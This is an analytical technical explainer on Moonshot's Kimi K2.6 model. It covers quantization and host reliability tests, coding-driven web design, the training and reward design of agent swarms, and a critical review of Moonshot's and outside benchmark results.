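Not all hosts run the weights in INT4, the format Moonshot released. NVIDIA's instructions use INT4 on H200s but convert the weights to NVFP4 on the newer B200s. NVFP4 is another four-bit format, whose levels are closer together near zero, and the newer chips can calculate with it directly. NVIDIA's figures, which SGLang's documentation reproduces, show no clear loss from the conversion. K2.6 scored 90.4 with NVFP4 and 90.9 with INT4 on GPQA-Diamond, and 54.4 with NVFP4 and 52.6 with INT4 on the programming test SciCode.

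Careless conversions add errors. One popular program sets the scale by dividing the largest weight by 8, while Kimi's format divides by 7. In the example above, the scale would be 0.00875, so a restored weight of 0.030 would become 0.02625. Unsloth measured a 1.8% error from this mismatch and nearly eliminated it by dividing by 7 instead. AMD warns of a similar loss in a faster version of K2.5 that uses one scale for up to 7,168 weights.

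Hosts can also mishandle the text that goes into and out of the model. A developer who tested a September 2025 version of K2 on vLLM got 218 valid tool calls from about 4,000 requests, while Moonshot's own service produced 1,286. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the failures to three faults. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also inserted stray code where an earlier message was empty, and it rejected tool calls whose labels were in a slightly different format from the one it expected. Fixing the prompts raised valid calls to 1,007, with no change to the weights.

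Another 318 calls still failed, some because the model called tools that weren't available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an invalid call. The service's perfect record of valid calls is therefore partly due to the Enforcer, which people who download the weights don't get.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot built a public test so that users could tell a weak model from a faulty host. The first version, described in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends a host 4,000 requests. It calculates an F1 score for whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does, and the share of calls that follow the required format. Neither result shows whether the model chose the right tool or sensible inputs.

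The F1 score can't reach 100% in practice because the model picks tokens partly at random. Moonshot's own service averaged 76% against itself on K2 Thinking, so the company accepts anything above 73%. In November 2025, two of the 13 outside hosts and engines fell below that, Novita AI at 72.2% and Chutes at 68.1%, though Novita AI's shortfall is too small to mean much. The share of calls with valid formatting varied more, from 100% at Fireworks to 84.6% at Together and 83.1% at Chutes.

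On the September version of K2, six hosts and engines scored between 72% and 76% for valid calls. Such similar scores suggest a shared cause, most likely the lack of an Enforcer.

Moonshot released a broader test alongside K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd scores users had reported for K2 Thinking came from wrong sampling settings, so the new test checks those first:

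| Check | What it looks for | Moonshot's own result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Wrong sampling settings | Hosts must pass before continuing |
| OCRBench | Faults in image input, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Errors in preparing images | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Cache faults and poor quantization, which show up in long outputs | 98.4 |
| ToolCall | Missed, unnecessary or badly formatted tool calls | Used as the reference |
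| SWE-Bench | Failures on whole programming tasks | Not given |

The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two eight-chip servers, and Moonshot hasn't released the SWE-Bench part. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but its announcement included no results for other companies.

SGLang's developers ran several of these benchmarks on K2.6, using eight H200s and the INT4 weights. They got 90.8 on OCRBench and 98.9 on AIME 2025, nearly the same as Moonshot's scores, so the released weights can match the official service on images and long reasoning. K2.6 did worse on tool calls, with formatting errors in 101 of the 970 it made. Moonshot advises adding software that enforces the format, which is important when hosting K2.6 for agents because an agent that makes thousands of calls would run into such errors often.

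## Coding-driven interface design

K2.6 outputs only text, so it designs a website or an app by writing code that a browser renders. In its launch post, Moonshot AI uses the term "coding-driven design" for turning a short prompt into a complete interface with a layout, animations and a "hero section", the large panel at the top of a page. The user can also start from a picture, such as a screenshot or a design mock-up.

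K2.6 designs an interface by writing its code, so the design is also the working page. An image generator would produce only a picture of a website, and design programs produce mock-ups of how an interface should look and behave, which a programmer usually still has to build. If K2.6 writes `grid-template-columns: 1fr 1fr 1fr`, the browser shows the products in three equal columns, and deleting one `1fr` leaves two.

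K2.6 can also convert a screenshot to code, which is a narrower task. In a demonstration on Moonshot AI's product page, it turns a complex dashboard design into working code. The colours, spacing and content are already chosen, and a tester can compare the result with the original. A prompt for a new website leaves those choices to the model and has no single correct answer, so quality is much harder to measure.

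### From a prompt to a web page

Moonshot AI's main product for coding-driven interface design was Kimi Websites, which ran on K2.6. Its help page, *Kimi Websites*, lists the steps the product takes. One sample prompt is for a coffee brand's website in muted earth tones, with a home page, a product page and a store locator.

K2.6 first works out what the site should contain, how it should look and what visitors should be able to do. It divides the work into design, programming and image preparation, then chooses programming tools such as React, a library for building interfaces from reusable parts, and Tailwind CSS, a collection of ready-made styles.

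The coffee site also needs pictures. K2.6 can't make a photo of a coffee cup, so it sends a written description to an image generator, which returns a file. It can use a video generator in the same way. The descriptions specify what each picture should show and a consistent style, but the quality of the pictures depends mostly on the generator.

Next, K2.6 writes the page's structure, styling and interactive parts. If the products should fade in as the visitor scrolls down, it writes code that detects when they come into view and raises their opacity from 0 to 1. In a launch-day post quoted in TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K2.6 on Kimi Chat and APIs* (2026), Moonshot advertised more elaborate effects, including video hero sections and shaders. Shaders are small programs that run on the visitor's graphics chip and calculate each pixel's colour. They can make a background ripple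 like liquid metal without an image file. The post also lists GSAP and Framer Motion, existing animation libraries that K2.6 can use for ordinary movement instead of writing every animation from scratch.

Finally, the software runs the page and K2.6 revises its code based on the preview. Moonshot doesn't say whether the model receives a screenshot or only text, such as error messages. Error messages wouldn't reveal a visual fault such as white text on a white background.

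The user can then describe a change, such as a darker navigation bar, or draw arrows and boxes on the preview and attach comments to them.

### Databases and logins

A website that only displays content needs just a front end, the part that runs in the visitor's browser. A "full-stack" site also has a back end, which runs on a server and stores data. If the coffee company wants customers to sign up for tastings, K2.6 has to write the form, a database table for names and dates, and the server code that saves each entry. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Websites Full-Stack Capabilities* gives a similar example, an event registration system in which administrators can see everyone who has signed up.

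In its launch post, Moonshot claims only "simple full-stack workflows" for lightweight uses such as logging transactions. Kimi Websites could let visitors log in with a Kimi account or a password, but not with a WeChat or GitHub account. It also couldn't connect to outside payment services or handle complex links to other companies' software. The coffee company could therefore collect sign-ups, but would need a programmer to take payments online.

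Moonshot AI's *Why not working?* lists common reasons a generated site may fail, including a test server that isn't running, a database that hasn't been set up and incorrect login settings. The site goes public only after the user clicks "Publish". Moonshot recommends the product for prototypes, demonstrations and basic data management, and advises a security review before any high-risk use. The review is especially important for users who can't program, because a login page may look fine and still handle passwords unsafely.

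### The model and the software around it

Moonshot made the launch examples with K2.6 Agent, from a single prompt but "with preconfigured harnesses and tools". A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent by giving it standing instructions, carrying out its tool calls and returning the results. K2.6 Agent has more than 20 tools, according to Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent overview*.

For websites, the harness also activates what Moonshot calls a "webapp-building SKILL". In agent software, a skill is usually a set of written instructions, often with sample files, for one kind of task. Some of the design taste in the finished pages may therefore come from the people at Moonshot who wrote the instructions.

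The work divides roughly like this:

| Part of the website | What K2.6 does | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and style | Writes the code | Supplies instructions, style libraries and optional templates |
| Images and video | Describes what it needs | Generates the files |
| Animation | Writes the code and chooses the effects | Supplies animation libraries and runs the code in the browser |
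| Database | Designs the tables and writes code to use them | Hosts the data |
| Login | Writes the login page and connects it | Checks Kimi accounts |
| Testing | Decides what to change | Runs the site in a sandbox |
| Publishing | Prepares the files | Puts the site online when the user asks |

Moonshot can change the product and its underlying model separately. AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* describes an agent mode from September 2025 that built multi-page websites with the original K2. Kimi Websites later delivered its files in a folder still named "okcomputer". In April 2026, Moonshot described Kimi Websites as generating front-end code. By July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Websites Feature Overview* also listed databases, logins and version history, while the model was still K2.6. The product is now called Kimi Build and uses K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Build Feature Overview*.

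People who download K2.6's weights get only the model. They can use it to write the code for a page, but to reproduce the launch examples they would need their own image and video generators, a sandbox, hosting, and instructions as good as Moonshot's.

### Which parts of K2.6 probably help

Moonshot hasn't published an ablation for interface design, an experiment that removes one part of a model or its training to see how much worse the results get. Any claim about which parts of K2.6 make it a better designer is therefore an inference. The most likely candidates are vision, training on code and rewards for visual quality. The training details below come from K2.5.

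K2.6 needs vision to reproduce an interface from a screenshot or screen recording, or to interpret a box the user draws on a preview. Vision could also help it detect overlapping text in its own work, if the harness sends it an image of the page. K2.6 doesn't need vision to work from a written prompt, since the original K2 handled only text and could already build websites in 2025.

K2.5's joint pre-training gave more weight to code and included screenshots. A model trained on many interfaces and a lot of interface code is more likely to learn which code produces which appearance. Moonshot's disclosures about the data mixture don't make clear how much of it paired a page with its own code.

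During K2.5's reinforcement learning, generative reward models scored the aesthetic quality of what its agents made, which may explain why the pages look polished in addition to working correctly. But if the reward models consistently score one style higher, training will push the model towards that style whatever the prompt.

Running K2.5 and K2.6 in the same harness would be a useful first test, because any difference in results would have to come from the models. Separating the effects of vision, code and rewards would require training several versions of K2.6, which only Moonshot could do.

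### Kimi Design Bench

Moonshot built an internal test called Kimi Design Bench with four categories: visual input tasks, landing pages, full-stack applications and general creative programming. The company compared K2.6 with Google AI Studio, a website where people can build apps with Google's Gemini models, and described the results across the categories as promising.

The launch post gives the results only in a chart. Latent Space's *Moonshot Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports that Moonshot claimed a "68.6% win+tie rate" against Gemini 3.1 Pro in front-end design. It doesn't name the benchmark, but this is very probably the comparison in the chart. SuanNi's *How Kimi K2.6 Redefines AI Agents* also identifies the opponent as a Gemini 3 model in Google AI Studio. Neither account gives separate scores for the four categories.

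The 68.6% figure is less impressive than it first looks, because it counts every tie in K2.6's favour. K2.6 lost 31.4% of the comparisons, but how many it won depends on the number of ties:

| Ties | K2.6 wins | Gemini wins | Gemini's own "win+tie" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.6% | 31.4% | 41.4% |
| 20% | 48.6% | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 68.6% |

If 10% of the comparisons were ties, K2.6 would have a large lead, but if just over 37% were, the two would be level and both companies could advertise the same 68.6%. The sampling error would be about nine points either way with 100 comparisons and about three with 1,000.

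The comparison may also be between two products rather than two models. Google AI Studio has its own harness, and if Moonshot used K2.6 Agent, as it did for the launch examples, image generators and standing instructions contributed to the result. That makes it a fair test for someone choosing where to build a website, but weaker evidence of which model is the better designer.

Moonshot hasn't published the tasks or described the judging, so outsiders can't tell whether the judges were people or models, or whether they knew which product had made each page. The categories also closely match what Kimi Websites offers. A private test is somewhat useful because other developers can't train on its tasks, and Moonshot can reuse it to check whether each new model improves. But Moonshot can also adjust its own model and harness until they do well on those tasks, so a good result may not carry over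 to other prompts.

*UI-Bench* (Jung et al., 2025), a test of tools that turn written prompts into apps, is more open. Jung and colleagues published a leaderboard and promised to release the websites that participants had rated, which would let readers judge the pages themselves.

Moonshot calls K2.6's interfaces "Awwwards-level" on its product page, after a site that gives awards for web design. Moonshot doesn't report any assessment by Awwwards, so the label is best treated as advertising.

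### Blind votes

The best outside evidence comes from Arena (formerly LMArena), which ranks models by public votes. In its web development test, two models do the same task, and a person picks the better result without knowing which model made it. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* reports that K2.6 scored 1,529 on 26 April 2026, ranking sixth of 67 models. LMArena's *Kimi-K2.6 is now live in the Arena* calls this a big improvement over K2.5 and puts K2.6 level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. K2.6 came second among open models.

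Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains how the scoring works for an earlier form of the test, WebDev Arena. Every model got the same standing instructions, which told it to act as an expert front-end engineer and a great designer (and promised it a $1 million tip). A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turned the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, the chance that model A beats model B is

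P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The gaps near the top in April were much smaller:

| Opponent | Opponent's score | Expected share of wins for K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,565 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,548 | 47% |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 1,534 | 49% |

K2.6 would be expected to win about nine in 20 votes against Claude Opus 4.7, the highest-scoring of the three. This supports Moonshot's claim that K2.6 was close to the leading models in web design that spring. It is also better evidence than Kimi Design Bench, because the voters had no stake in the outcome and Moonshot didn't choose the prompts. Arena presumably ran K2.6 without Moonshot's agent software, so the score should reflect the model more directly.

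Voting also has limits, because a person comparing two pages can see whether they look good and try a few buttons, but probably won't check how the pages store passwords or how easily another programmer could change the code. An attractive page with a hidden fault may therefore beat a plainer one that is better built.

The news site Aigazine reported that K2.5 had placed first on Design Arena, another ranking based on votes, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, and led in eight categories. Moonshot's strength in design thus predates K2.6, although that ranking doesn't measure how much K2.6 improved on K2.5.

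In one published hands-on test, summarised in *Kimmy K2.6 Agent Swarm Launches Web Agency in 40 Minutes*, K2.6 took 12 minutes to build a site that compares computer memory prices. The site collected prices from Amazon, Newegg and Best Buy, had a button to refresh them, and let visitors compare products in a table. K2.6 used plain JavaScript on the front end instead of React, a sensible choice for a site this small. The summary also mentions fixes for missing images and says that the sites K2.6 made for local businesses looked alike unless the prompts were detailed. Rewards that favour one style could explain the similarity, but so could templates in the harness. A single demonstration isn't enough to tell which, or to show how often K2.6 succeeds at such tasks.

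Kimi K3 did considerably better than K2.6 on Arena's test three months later, coming first in six of the seven front-end categories. *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* (James, 2026) reported its win over Anthropic's model in July, and *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means* (Coutures, Drew and Holmes) notes that it also finished ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. K3's preliminary score of 1,679 was 150 points above K2.6's, which implies that K3 would win about 70% of votes between the two. This estimate is rough because the scores are from different months and Arena recalculates them as new models and votes come in.

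## Agent swarms: training one model to direct many

In one of Moonshot's launch examples, K2.6 found 30 shops in Los Angeles that had no website and built a page for each. A single agent would have to work through the shops one at a time, while an agent swarm divides them among many agents that work at once. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, splits up the task, writes instructions for the other copies (the sub-agents), and combines their results.

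Moonshot AI's launch post gives the maximum size of K2.6's swarms and describes a few new features. The training method comes from K2.5. Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* attributes K2.6's swarm to the same method, but doesn't say whether Moonshot trained K2.6 further with it.

### What the orchestrator does

The orchestrator can search the web, open pages and run code, like any K2.5 agent. The *Kimi K2.5* report lists two extra tools: `create_subagent`, which creates a sub-agent with a name and standing instructions, and `assign_task`, which sends a sub-agent a job. The orchestrator can send many jobs at once, and each sub-agent returns a single message when it finishes.

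Suppose a user wants to find the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. The orchestrator could write instructions for a "creator researcher" sub-agent and assign it 100 jobs, one per niche. Each sub-agent might read dozens of pages in its own context window, but the orchestrator receives only 100 short answers.

Developers were already combining several models, usually with a fixed script. One model might plan, another write and another check, in an order the programmer chose. Moonshot traces its idea to such a script. According to the Kimi post that introduced the feature, an employee was writing a program for Kimi to collect stock market information. At about the hundredth line of if-else rules, she realised she was coding a multi-agent system by hand. In a swarm, the model instead decides during the task whether to divide it, how many sub-agents to create and what each should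 do.

A swarm is also unrelated to mixture of experts, although both divide work among specialists. K2.6's experts are parts of one network, and a router selects among them for every token. A sub-agent is a complete running copy of the model, with all its experts, and it exchanges text with the orchestrator. K2.6 uses its experts whether or not it is part of a swarm, and a dense model could also run a swarm.

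### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). It uses the same objective as the rest of K2.5's reinforcement learning, but trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed copies of the model that Moonshot saved partway through training. The training software treats the sub-agents' messages like results from any other tool.

Moonshot froze the sub-agents because it is hard to tell which agent is responsible for a result. Suppose 12 sub-agents each research one company, and the final table is wrong because one of them misread a figure. If Moonshot trained all 12 on the shared result, the low reward would also penalize the 11 that worked correctly. With frozen sub-agents, the reward changes only how the orchestrator divides the work, words the instructions and combines the answers. A sub-agent's mistake can still lower the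 orchestrator's reward when the orchestrator did nothing wrong, but this effect should average out over many attempts.

Freezing the sub-agents also makes training more stable. If the sub-agents were learning too, instructions that worked at one point might fail later because they had changed.

The drawback is that sub-agents don't learn from working in a swarm. They might otherwise learn to write reports that the orchestrator can use more easily. Moonshot doesn't report an experiment that trains the orchestrator and sub-agents together, so the effect of this choice on performance is unknown. To save computation, Moonshot used small models as sub-agents at first and larger ones later.

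### The three-part reward

The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents and r_finish is based on the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra rewards count.

Moonshot added a reward, r_parallel, to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. K2.5's training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the orchestrator works alone in all of them, the comparison can't show that delegating would have been better. Its early attempts to delegate are probably clumsy, so working alone may score higher at first. The extra reward keeps the orchestrator delegating long enough to improve.

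On its own, r_parallel would encourage spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator raises its reward by creating dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do. To counter this, Moonshot added r_finish, which rewards the share of assigned subtasks completed. If sub-agents complete 10 of 50 subtasks, the finish rate is 20%, while an orchestrator that assigns only 10 achievable subtasks can reach 100%.

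A loophole remains because 50 trivial subtasks would also have a finish rate of 100%. Moonshot closes it by gradually lowering λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only the final result counts by the end of training. It hasn't published their starting values or how quickly they fall.

The training tasks also favour delegation. Moonshot wrote prompts for tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within the step limit, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts don't include instructions to work in parallel. In Moonshot's plots, accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel both rise during training.

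*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but concludes that Moonshot has disclosed too little for others to reproduce the training. Moonshot also doesn't compare K2.5 with an otherwise identical model that has the same tools but no PARL training, so readers can't tell how much of the swarm's performance comes from PARL and how much from having sub-agents.

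### Critical steps

Moonshot limits each attempt by its critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when agents run in parallel. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, usually in one step, and may start a group of sub-agents. The stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

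If the orchestrator uses one step to start 12 sub-agents and each takes 20 steps, the stage takes 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps. If one sub-agent takes 60 steps, the stage takes 1 + 60 = 61, even though the other 11 finish after 20. The orchestrator can bring the total back to 21 by dividing the 60-step job equally among three sub-agents.

| How the work is done | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
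| One agent does 240 steps of work alone | 240 | 240 |
| 12 sub-agents take 20 steps each | 241 | 21 |
| 11 sub-agents take 20 steps and one takes 60 | 281 | 61 |
| 14 sub-agents take 20 steps each | 281 | 21 |
| 300 sub-agents take 20 steps each | 6,001 | 21 |

This gives the orchestrator a reason to divide work evenly but no reason to save money, because 300 sub-agents take the same number of critical steps as 12. Moonshot is right that pointless sub-agents bring little benefit under this measure, but it doesn't penalize them either.

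Critical steps are also only a rough guide to waiting time, because a step might be a quick search or a long piece of reasoning. With hundreds of sub-agents, some may have to wait for an available chip.

### K2.5's results

Moonshot compared K2.5 working alone with a K2.5 swarm on three tests:

| Test | One agent | Swarm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts) | 60.6 | 78.4 | +17.8 |
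| WideSearch (filling in large tables) | 72.7 | 79.0 | +6.3 |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 | +16.7 |

Moonshot designed the in-house test for swarms. Its tasks include reading more than 100 documents and writing texts longer than 100,000 words, so a large gain on this test is unsurprising.

On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its advantage grew as Moonshot raised the target score from 30% to 70%. The single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 units, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. A larger table requires more searches, which a single agent must do in sequence but a swarm can spread over more sub-agents.

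It isn't clear whether Moonshot measured this as elapsed time. The technical report calls it execution time, but the *Kimi K2.5* launch post describes a reduction in critical steps that translates into a speedup of up to 4.5 times. The post also reports an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which would be a fivefold speedup, but doesn't describe the tasks.

### A fairer comparison

Most of the swarm's BrowseComp gain disappears when the single agent can manage its context. Discard-all, which clears the agent's whole history when the context gets too long, raised K2.5's score by 14.3 points, and the swarm scored only 3.5 points higher than that.

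| | One agent, no context management | One agent, discard-all | Swarm | Swarm's gain over discard-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 | +3.5 |
| K2.6 | Not published | 83.2 | 86.3 | +3.1 |

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about two points either way. Neither gain would be convincing alone, but similar gains with both models make a small improvement likely.

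The swarm has a clearer advantage in speed. In Moonshot's plots for K2.5, it reaches higher accuracy than discard-all with far fewer critical steps, and Kimi puts the reduction at about 40%. (The same help page says that the swarm raised BrowseComp accuracy from 15.9% to 33.3%. Those figures don't match the technical report, and Kimi doesn't explain the test behind them.)

The WideSearch comparison has the same weakness, because K2.5's single agent had no context management there either. A single K2.6 agent that could hide old tool results scored 80.8, higher than K2.5's swarm. K2.6 is better in other ways, so this doesn't show what hiding them would have done for K2.5. Moonshot hasn't published a WideSearch score for a K2.6 swarm.

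The swarm and the single agent also differ in how much computation they use. On BrowseComp, K2.5's orchestrator could take only 15 steps, but each of its sub-agents could take up to 100. Moonshot doesn't report how many tokens the swarm or the single agent used. A stricter test would give the single agent the same token budget as the swarm, perhaps letting it make several attempts and choose the most common answer.

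### What changed in K2.6

K2.6's swarm can use up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, compared with 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. If a swarm reached both limits, each sub-agent would take an average of about 13 steps in K2.6 and 15 in K2.5, so the new limits allow wider searches but not more work by each sub-agent.

Moonshot has published no experiment that isolates the effect of the larger numbers, such as running K2.6 on the same tasks with limits of 100 and 300 sub-agents. The BrowseComp results don't isolate it either, because Moonshot doesn't say how many sub-agents K2.6 used. The swarm's advantage over discard-all was slightly smaller in K2.6 than in K2.5, but slightly larger as a share of the remaining errors (18% compared with 14%).

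Some of Moonshot's examples don't need the higher limit. In one, K2.6 read a CV, created 100 sub-agents to find 100 suitable jobs in California, and wrote a customised CV for each job. The help page lists 300 sub-agents for the YouTube task, but the caption below gives 100, as does the original K2.5 post.

Moonshot also says K2.6 combines more kinds of work in one run. Some sub-agents can search broadly while others study a subject in depth, and the swarm can deliver documents, websites, slides and spreadsheets together.

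The launch post also introduces Claw Groups, which Moonshot released as a research preview. While an ordinary swarm creates its own sub-agents for a task, a Claw Group uses existing agents that users bring. These agents can run any model on any device and keep their own tools and memory. People can also take part. K2.6 coordinates the group and assigns each job to an agent with suitable skills.

If an agent fails or stalls, K2.6 can give its job to another agent or divide the job differently. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* describes this as part of the ordinary swarm too. Reassigning work matters more as the number of agents grows. If each of 300 sub-agents had an independent 1% chance of failing, at least one would fail in about 95% of runs.

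Moonshot says it used Claw Groups for its own marketing, with separate agents making demos, benchmarks, videos and social media posts. It gives no success rates and doesn't say whether K2.6 was trained to direct other companies' models, whose strengths and mistakes may differ from those of the Kimi sub-agents used in K2.5's training.

Moonshot kept the limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps when it moved the product to Kimi K3, according to Kimi's newer *Agent Swarm* help page.

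### When several agents beat one

Most published comparisons don't favour multi-agent systems. *PACE* (2026) combines results from many studies, including 358 comparisons between a multi-agent system and a single agent making one attempt. The multi-agent systems scored 3.2 points lower on average and won 37% of these comparisons. Giving each study equal weight reduces the gap to one point. When the single agent could make several attempts, the multi-agent systems scored 5.1 points lower.

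*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any that wasn't in the original. An ideal single agent that sees C should therefore do at least as well as a team that sees only M.

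The argument assumes that one agent can fit all of C in its context and use it well. A swarm is most useful when that assumption fails. If 100 sub-agents each read 50,000 tokens of web pages, they read 5 million in total, about 19 times what fits in K2.6's context window. A single agent would have to discard most of that text.

Some of the evidence in *PACE* supports this. One study found that multi-agent systems did better on financial research, which is easy to divide, and worse on software and planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Another found that multi-agent systems led by 7.7 points when a 100-token limit cut off the single agent's reasoning, but fell behind once it could use 500 tokens. Similarly, K2.5's swarm had a much larger lead on BrowseComp when the single agent kept running out of context.

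*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), a paper from outside Moonshot, describes ParaManager, a small model trained to assign subtasks in parallel. It averaged 70.5 across mathematics, science and coding tests, compared with 66.2 for an orchestrator that assigns subtasks one at a time. But ParaManager's average fell to 65.5 when all its sub-agents used the same model. Much of its advantage seems to come from combining different models, which an ordinary Kimi swarm doesn't do. Claw Groups could combine them if users bring agents that run on other models.

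### K2.5 in an independent swarm test

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on eight tasks with 50 examples each. All ten directed sub-agents from the same pool of smaller models. K2.5 came ninth:

| Orchestrator | Average of eight tasks | Downloading files | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 31.7 |
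| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.4 | 79.5 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5-mini alone, no swarm | 24.4 | 45.7 | 6.3 |

K2.5 did worst on the kinds of task that PARL was supposed to help with. Moonshot had included large downloads and wide searches in the training, yet on downloads the K2.5 swarm scored lower than GPT-5-mini working alone. K2.5 did better at delegating specialised work, coming second to GPT-5.4 at tracing the causes of software failures and in a treasure hunt that required sub-agents with different roles.

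The test also measured how many sub-agents ran at once and how much time this saved. K2.5 ran the most, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. K2.5 had evidently learned to start many sub-agents but was less good at dividing the work to save time.

The set-up probably put K2.5 at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues didn't let the orchestrator use tools itself, hid part of the task from it, and made it choose among models from other companies, whereas K2.5 had trained with its own tools and with Kimi sub-agents. The scores, which don't cover K2.6, are therefore better evidence of how well K2.5's skills carry over to unfamiliar software than of how well Moonshot's product works.

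Gao and colleagues also compared their swarm with a system that runs sub-agents one after another, using GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator in both. On wide search, the swarm scored 38.7 and the other system 38.6, so running sub-agents in parallel doesn't seem to have improved the answers there, though it can still save time. The swarm scored much higher on questions about many documents, 48.8 to 36.0, but the systems also differ in other ways.

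### What a swarm costs

A swarm can use fewer tokens than a single agent on the same task, because an agent's whole context counts as input again at every step. Suppose an agent reads 40 files of 5,000 tokens each, one per step. It processes 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last, for a total of 4.1 million. If ten sub-agents read four files each, they process 500,000 tokens in total.

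Caching reduces the difference. Moonshot launched K2.6 at $0.95 per million new input tokens and $0.16 per million cached ones. At those prices, the input would cost about $0.81 for the single agent and $0.24 for the sub-agents, excluding the orchestrator's work and all output.

Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models, built its own open-source version of the Kimi swarm and used K2.6 to look for security flaws in 512 of its source files. The run used 5.6 million tokens and cost about $6.70. The agents reported 18 vulnerabilities, each of which another agent had tried and failed to refute.

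Doubleword estimates that one Claude Opus agent would have needed about 300 million tokens and $300 for the same job. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because Claude Opus is a different and more expensive model, and Doubleword projected its cost from a run that covered only about 7% of the code. Doubleword also doesn't say how many flaws Claude Opus would have found. Its software can run the same audit with a single K2.6 agent, which would be a much better test, but the published comparison doesn't include such a run.

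According to Kimi, a swarm task in Moonshot's product uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task. This is probably partly because people give swarms larger jobs, but sub-agents that can't see each other's work may also repeat searches. Moonshot doesn't publish how many credits the same job uses with and without a swarm, so users have to judge whether the time saved is worth the extra credits.

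## Benchmark results from Moonshot and from outsiders

Most of the evidence that K2.6 improved on K2.5 comes from Moonshot. The launch post and the model card have the same table of 33 scores for K2.6, each beside K2.5's score. Most rows also include scores for three closed models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What the tests measure

Question-answering benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond compare the model's answers with the correct ones, while agent benchmarks give the model tools and a task, then check what it produced or changed.

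SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets the code as it was before a programmer fixed the problem, and passes if the project's tests succeed after its edits. SWE-Bench Pro has harder problems, which usually require changes to several files. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as setting up a server, and Toolathlon has 108 tasks in everyday software such as calendars and spreadsheets.

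These selected scores from Moonshot AI's launch post are as of April 2026. An asterisk marks a rival's score that Moonshot measured itself.

| Test | What the model does | K2.6 | K2.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Errands across several apps | 50.0 | 27.8 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| MCPMark | Jobs in databases, files and web services | 55.9 | 29.5 | 62.5* | 56.7* | 55.9* |
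| APEX-Agents | Work from banking, consulting and law | 27.9 | 11.5 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operates a desktop computer | 73.1 | 63.3 | 75.0 | 72.7 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line jobs | 66.7 | 50.8 | 65.4* | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software repairs | 58.6 | 50.7 | 57.7 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs in Python | 80.2 | 76.8 | – | 80.8 | 80.6 |
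| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions, with search and Python | 54.0 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The same questions, without tools | 34.7 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90.5 | 87.6 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
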